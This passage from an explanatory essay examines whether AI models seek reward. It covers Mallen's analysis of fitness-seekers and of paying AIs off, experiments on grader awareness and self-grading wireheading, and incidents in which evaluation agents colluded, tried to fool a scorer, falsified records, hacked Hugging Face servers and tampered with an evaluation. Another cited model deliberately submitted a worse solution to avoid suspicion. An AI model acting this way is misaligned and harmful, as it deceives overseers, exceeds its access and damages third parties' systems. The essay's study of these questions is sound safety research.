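An AI that wants reward on the current episode can't do much harm if the episode is short. If it receives its reward after writing one small program, it probably has no time to take power first. But if it treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking power becomes a more realistic way to get reward. It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do in deployment if nobody were giving out reward. According to Mallen, it might act as if it were still in training, or fall back on its other drives.

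Copies of this AI would be reluctant to cooperate because each wants its own reward, whereas copies of a paperclip maximizer share the goal of more paperclips. One copy would report another for cheating if doing so earned it more reward. An AI that cares only about the return on each action has the same problem within a single episode. Once it controls the reward system, it has no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that made this possible, so it has less reason to take those actions in the first place. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI that controlled the rewards could reward its helpers at almost no loss to itself, and even a slight inclination to return favours would be enough for it to do so.

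An AI might instead want reward for all of its copies, in this episode and in later ones. The copies would then share a goal, so they would have reason to cover for one another and to care about what happens after the episode ends. In practice this is close to scheming, even though the AI differs from the safer kind only in how much it counts as part of itself.

Training could favor either an AI that wants reward only for itself or one with the wider goal of reward for all its copies. If episodes affect one another, a copy that sacrifices its own reward to help another copy will score worse, and training should weaken the wider goal. If episodes are isolated, the wider goal doesn't lower the score and may survive. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text that treats all copies of a model as one individual with one name, which may make the wider goal more natural for them.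 Mallen also expects narrow goals to be unstable once an AI reflects on them. An AI that wants only its current reward has little reason to preserve that want for the future, while an AI with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to preserve it.

### Giving the AI what it wants

If an AI only wants a high number, its developers could give it one. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen compares this desire to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. In the paper's main example, developers give an AI a reward of 1 after each task unless they catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. They use the reward to calculate a training update, as the AI wants, but never deploy the updated version. The AI is more or less wireheading with its developers'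 permission, and it doesn't have to defend anything.

To find the right payment, the developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of the thing it most wants that they can easily provide. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. If getting that thing is worth 1 to the AI and missing out is worth 0, the payment is worth 0.99. Suppose the AI believes that the developers will keep their promise with probability *q*, and that an attempt to take control would succeed with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth 0.99*q* and the attempt is worth *p*, so the AI should cooperate unless *p* exceeds 0.99*q*. If it is 95% sure of being given the payment, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 94%. If it is only 50% sure, that threshold falls to about 50%, so the developers' reputation matters a lot.

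The developers also have to find out what the AI wants. When Mallen tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. An AI might hide what it wants because it expects disapproval, or because it also has more ambitious goals. If a tenth of its motivation is ambitious and the rest is easy to satisfy, satisfying the rest could leave the ambitious tenth to drive its behavior, although the AI would still have rewards to lose if someone caught it. A satisfied AI might also get lazy, leaving the company with the idle machine that the objectors predicted.

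Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that an outsider, or another AI with larger ambitions, could make the same offer, promising reward to AIs that help it seize power. The promise would be believable if the attempt looked likely to succeed, because the winner could keep it with a small share of its resources.

### Taking control to secure a modest want

Mallen doesn't expect offering an AI reward to work indefinitely. As the AI becomes more capable, it could become almost certain to succeed at taking control, while its chance of receiving the promised reward still depends on people. They might change their minds, lose power to someone else, or build a stronger AI that has no interest in honouring the deal. An AI that is 99.9% sure of taking control successfully and 95% sure of receiving the promised reward would do better by taking control, even if all it wants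 is a reward of 1.

Harm to people carries no weight in that calculation. If the AI wants only a modest amount, people can easily provide it, so the AI gains less by fighting them. But a modest want gives the AI no reason to spare them once fighting is the safer option. Cohen's reply about capped rewards relies on the same point.

In the later analysis, Mallen has two doubts about this story. Reward on one episode is an unambitious goal, so it may not directly motivate an AI to take over the world. AIs capable of taking over may also no longer be fitness-seekers, because competition and reflection may have given them more ambitious goals. The second possibility isn't reassuring, because an AI with more ambitious goals would be harder to placate.

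## Experiments and incidents: what current models do

Researchers can partly measure whether training makes a model want reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that wants a high score will behave the same as one that wants what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

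### The grader gap

The researchers first had a language model write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. They trained one copy of the test model on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The code was in Python, where the choice doesn't affect what a program does.

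Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. The grader gap is the share of programs with double quotes from the copy that believes the grader likes them, minus the other copy's share. For example, hypothetical shares of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and the leadership would have a gap near zero. A share already close to 100% can't rise much, so the researchers often compare log-odds instead. The log-odds of a share *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is about twice as large as a rise from 50% to 75%.

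The researchers include a second authority because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake. They also keep the preference out of the prompt, because a model might not believe it there or might suspect a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

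They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average, the grader gap rose over the run, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When neither authority was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more sensitive to authority in general.

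The same thing happened with honesty, where the stakes are higher than with quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before seeing any of the documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise at a rate close to 87%, so it was already breaking most of its promises and mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

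This isn't a full counterexample to Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce reward optimizers, because the reward was for finishing the task and the model didn't try to influence the reward signal. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward only shapes a model's habits and that the model never considers reward when choosing what to do.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Redwood gave them coding tasks and rewarded any program that passed a set of automatic tests. Both models learned to edit the tests, which Everitt and colleagues would call tampering with the reward function. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in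 the original. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss model in particular seems to have learned a broader interest in what the grader rewards, in addition to learning to edit tests.

These results support claim 1 more than Turner's original essay would suggest, but they come from short tasks, a single o3 run and checkpoints that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. The method also can't distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The objection applies only to the first kind. A model that pleases its grader to gain influence later has no reason to stop acting once its score is at the maximum.

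Models that had more than capabilities training also show some signs of the same interest. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. They also cite a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A believer in the Lebowski Theorem would expect the model to take the perfect score.

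### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to let a model wirehead is to have it grade its own work and use that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to do single-digit arithmetic, decide whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training. In the first, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

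When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the summaries' outside score was about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as a model's average self-grade minus its average outside score. When the grade was the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, but near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Separating grades from reward removed much of the inflation, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence about a task with no clear right answer.

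Africa and Ting also prove that wireheading is the best strategy under certain conditions. Suppose the model earns 1 at every step by giving itself full marks, and at most *r*, which is less than 1, by working honestly. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, permanent wireheading is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Doing one step of honest work first is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − *r* less. For example, if an honest summary earns 0.2, writing one before wireheading lowers the model's total reward by 0.8.

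The proof assumes that the model can give itself full marks whatever else happens. A wirehead in that situation has no reason to defend its reward. The models in the experiment could only write answers and grades, so they had no way to act against anyone, and there was no engineer who might interfere with their grading.

We can't infer much about what the models wanted from the experiment, either. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so a model could learn to write "1" under every summary without learning what the number does. The experiment does show that training can quickly produce wireheading when it is this easy. It also casts some doubt on the objectors' prediction that a wireheading AI would sit idle, since Mistral inflated its grades and still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

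### Models that can see their reward

Companies increasingly show AI agents the numbers they are meant to improve, such as an account balance or a sales dashboard. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models in an artificial environment called MoneyWorld that displayed the model's payoff. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff even when this made them do worse at the real task, and they did the same in kinds of tasks they hadn't trained on. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest. When the researchers changed what the display rewarded, the models that had learned to chase it changed their behavior to match.

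The training contained only innocuous tasks about money, but a model that otherwise always chose the safe action chose an unsafe one whenever the dashboard showed a reward for it. When the researchers hid the dashboard, the model went back to the safe action. Mallen's analysis left open what a reward-seeker does when nobody is offering it reward. This result is some evidence on that question, since these models seem to fall back on their earlier habits.

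This failure differs from that of a wirehead that ignores the world. Che and Wu controlled the display, so the models could raise their payoff only by doing what it rewarded. If a company's dashboard rewards something harmful, an AI like this could do harm without tampering with its reward channel.

Models don't always tamper with their reward when they can. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) recounts deliberately constructed trials in which Denison and colleagues saw a model do so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45, the model tried to hide what it had done. A company that runs millions of agents would still see tampering often.

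### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent has to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and reasoning, and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

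OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, fool it, and falsify their records. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for information about the scorer. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

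The agents were worried about a scorer who would read their records, but OpenAI's scoring didn't involve reading them, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. According to the objection, a clever AI will take the easiest route to a high score. These agents had found a very easy route but didn't take it because they weren't sure the score would stand, and their attempts to make sure led to an attack on another company. Cohen's reply about capped rewards relies on the same motive.

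It is less clear that the agents wanted the score itself. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. In May, an agent in a training run had already used someone else's exposed login token to search Hugging Face for a file it needed for its task. An AI that only wanted to finish its task might do that, but learning how the scorer works wouldn't help it exploit a program. Wijk and colleagues used AI assistants to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The assistants found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and classified it as the main motive for about 60. The investigators had little time to check these figures, and they warn that the assistants made mistakes. If the figures are roughly right, many of the agents were behaving like Mallen's fitness-seekers.

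The agents were also more willing to cooperate than you would expect of AIs that each want only their own reward. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agreed to end its run early although it had a large budget left. It had already seen its flag in a way it thought the scorer would punish, and reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". But another agent deleted its experiment minutes before submitting because it didn't want to endanger its result. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which may explain much of the cooperation.

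Many agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and none tried to alert a human. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues don't describe any hostility towards Hugging Face. The company had something that might help with the score, much as people in the energy argument have something that might help to protect the camera.

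### Changing the evaluation

Agents also tried to change the evaluation itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, starting on July 9 an agent tried to replace the program it was supposed to break into with a version it controlled, which would have let it complete its task. It got the replacement into an internal software repository, but OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation ran it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. They may also have exposed part of the company's infrastructure to the internet.

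The attempted swap resembles the factory AI taping a photograph in front of its camera. But ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the agent was interfering with a score that didn't feed back into its training. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 and soon stopped the evaluation. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for released models. Because these conditions were unusual, we can't infer from the incidents how often an ordinary agent would behave like this. But the incidents do show that an interest in scores can lead AIs to act on other people's systems, so that interest is not harmless.

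Companies other than OpenAI have also been affected. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, agents at Anthropic have escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

In tests cited by Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack, used its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. But a low rate of detected cheating wouldn't prove that a model has no interest in its score. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose what users preferred because they expected graders to reward that choice.

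### After the reward is secure

No one seems to have let a model secure its reward permanently and then studied what it did next. Claim 3, that an AI has no reason to act against people after tampering, is therefore untested. An ExploitGym agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it has no time afterward to guard its score. Many of the agents at Hugging Face never submitted an answer, because something outside their control, probably a shutdown, ended their runs on July 12.

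A few hints favour the objectors. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some noticed that their access no longer worked and just waited or told the others. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* also mentions a study of reward-seekers that found no evidence of general self-preservation or interest in reward beyond the current episode. But the agents that lost access had not secured a high score, so they weren't in the position of a wirehead facing an engineer who has come to reset its counter.

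Developers could extend Mallen's honest test to cover this. Once the model had set its reward to the maximum, they would let it learn that someone would reset the reward in an hour, and leave it some way to prevent the reset. If the model interfered, that would be strong evidence against claim 3. If it did nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because Cohen also expects AIs to behave well when they are too weak to take over.
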